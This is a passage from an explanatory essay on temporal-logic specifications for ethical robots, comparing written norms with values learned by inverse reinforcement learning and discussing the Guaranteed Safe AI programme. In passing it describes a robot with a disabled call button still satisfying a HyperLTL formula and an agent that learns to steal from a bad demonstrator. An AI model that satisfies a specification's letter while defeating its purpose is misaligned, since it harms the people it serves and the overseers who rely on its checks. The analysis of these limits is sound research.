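| SUNY | 12.0 / 0.01 | 11.5 / 0 | 12.5 / 0 |
| MIT | 41.3 / 0.20 | 33.5 / 0 | 23.2 / 0 |

HypRL found much shorter routes on three maps. On two of these, it averaged more collisions than the hand-written reward did, although the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. The formula forbids all collisions, but the agents learned it only as a reward, and only the shield prevented every collision.

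These tasks all concern coordination, so they do not show that an agent can learn to be fair. *HyPOLE* (2026) applies hyperproperties to teams of agents that observe only part of their environment and notes that expressive specifications have risks as well as benefits.

HyperLTL has limits of its own, and the call button illustrates one. A designer might require that for every run there is another in which the robot stays docked and the patients make the same requests:

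∀τ ∃τ′. G dock_τ′ ∧ G(request_τ ↔ request_τ′).

The robot with the disabled button still passes. Patients might make no requests on a given night even if the robot stays docked, so a matching run exists. To detect the problem, the designer would have to compare how often patients make requests with and without the robot, which HyperLTL can't express because it has no probabilities.

### What counts as harm

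A designer can easily write G¬harm, but the labelling function has to determine whether an injection, a delay, or a blunt answer to a frightened patient counts as harm. The formula specifies only that harm must never occur, so whoever defines the label makes the ethical judgement. The fairness rule has the same difficulty with "similar", because two patients may have the same diagnosis when only one has somebody at home to look after her.

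People may disagree about harm even when they know all the facts, whereas everyone can agree on the right answer when a detector mistakes a poster for a pharmacy. Kroll observes in *Accountability in Computer Systems* that values such as fairness, privacy and justice are abstract and contested, which makes them hard to define and to specify as concretely as engineers need.

Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable set of propositions may not be available in practice, but argue that the problem is not specific to logic because reward-learning methods also tend to need a list of features. An algorithm might learn the propositions from raw sensor data, though they concede that this could make the system harder to interpret. A more expressive language does not solve the problem either. *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (Yang, 2025) extends the learnability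 theorem for LTL to any continuous and computable objective, but someone must still be able to write a program that evaluates the objective.

In practice, a designer would replace "harm" with a list of events that sensors can detect, such as a dose above the prescribed amount or contact above a certain force. Staff can inspect the list and ask for changes, but a robot that avoids everything on it can still humiliate a patient.

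### Written norms and learned values

Some researchers would rather have AI systems learn values from people than follow written rules. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. According to Arnold and colleagues, Stuart Russell and others favour it because explicit rules seem too rigid to apply across many domains, the law itself has to adapt to circumstances, and a system that learns what people want from their behaviour needs no complete list of rules. Kasenberg explains in *AI Ethics* that the more behaviour a robot observes, the better it estimates the reward function and the better it behaves.

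Arnold and colleagues object that people often set a bad example. In their simulated shop, an agent can buy a trinket or steal it. The trinket is worth 60 to the agent and costs 30, and a thief who is caught loses 100. Ignoring a small time penalty, buying earns 30 and stealing earns 60 − 100p on average, where p is the chance of being caught. Stealing earns more whenever p is below 30%, and an algorithm that infers values from such an agent learns to steal. They concede that this problem affects any method that learns by observation, including one that infers norms, but argue that people can correct an explicit norm more easily than an opaque reward.

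People also want a system to be accountable for what it does. A robot that learned to stand in line by imitation can report what it learned, but people may also want to know why it is standing there and which norm it is following. A norm can also cover situations that nobody has demonstrated. For example, a robot should not have to observe or try a stabbing to learn that it is wrong.

They propose a hybrid in which the agent stores norms as logical formulas and maximises its reward only among the actions that best satisfy them. The agent can learn the norms from instructions in ordinary language or infer them from behaviour. They agree with their opponents that programming all of morality by hand is intractable, so they disagree mainly about whether people should be able to read what the agent learns.

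Kasenberg and colleagues tested one part of this argument with a simulated care robot. A patient occasionally gives or withdraws consent, and the robot must provide care exactly when the latest signal was consent. A demonstrator followed this norm for 30 runs of 30 steps, and an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred a reward from its behaviour. In each of 500 trials, the resulting policy took the wrong action in 30% to 70% of steps. The researchers attribute these errors to a lack of memory, because the state does not include the patient's current preference. They argue that adding it would require the designer to know beforehand which norm the robot will learn.

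The example is weaker than it looks, because a reward for pairs of states and actions would have been enough. The state records whether the robot gave care at the previous step, so the robot can obey the norm by repeating its last action until a new signal arrives. The algorithm could not learn this because it built the reward from six features, one for each state. The next signal does not depend on the robot's action, so a reward for states alone favours the same action everywhere.

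Their formula also uses the ordinary "until", so a real patient who never withdrew consent would make it false.

Arnold and colleagues give an example of a norm that does require memory. A reward machine can supply that memory, so the example is an argument against simple rewards rather than against learning values. The stronger argument for written norms is that people can inspect and contest them. The studies of how people read formulas weaken that argument, since participants often misjudged what a specification permitted.

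*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues against starting from preferences, because they do not capture the full meaning of human values. It proposes aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected should negotiate. For a hospital robot, this would mean asking what patients and staff can reasonably expect of it, and temporal logic formulas could record some of the answers.

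### Narrow requirements and values as a whole

Formal specifications are central to the Guaranteed Safe AI programme, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. In this programme, a verifier must prove that an AI system meets a specification of acceptable outcomes within a mathematical model of the world. The shield for the water tank is a small example, in which the abstraction of the tank is the model, the safety formula is the specification, and the solved game provides the proof. Supporters want the kind of assurance that engineers give for bridges and aircraft, which testing alone cannot provide for a system that may meet new situations.

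Critics such as Andrew Dickson doubt that such proofs can cover the physical world, because they require models and measurements far more detailed than anyone has. The water tank is a small example of this problem, since a new pump invalidated the shield. Even with a perfect model, the specification would still have all the limits above. The programme is therefore more plausible for a specific danger that people can describe, such as a tank overflowing, than for human values in general.

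Any finite list of rules also omits what nobody foresaw. A hospital may forbid its robot from entering the sterile room but forget that the robot's camera records visitors' conversations. Learning from people does not reliably solve this problem, because an algorithm may have no examples of the new situation either. One advantage of written rules is that once someone notices the omission, the hospital can add a rule about recording and check it separately from the others.

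People also disagree and change their minds. People on one ward may want the robot to wake patients for their medicine, while those on another want it to let patients sleep. Either policy can be written as a formula, but the formula doesn't determine which one the hospital should adopt. Kroll regards such design choices as political because they distribute benefits and burdens among people. He argues that those who create and operate a system remain accountable for its effects even when values are hard to specify.

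A formula works best for a requirement that people largely agree on and whose violation is an event staff can recognise. "Never enter the sterile room" nearly fits, once the hospital has settled the exceptions and what the robot must do after a violation. "Be kind to children" does not fit, because kindness, as Arnold and colleagues describe it, is an aspiration that people can fulfil to different degrees, from helping a child who has fallen in the street to finding homes for hundreds of refugee families. A designer could write a formula that requires the robot to call a nurse when a child falls, but the robot could satisfy it without being kind in any other way.
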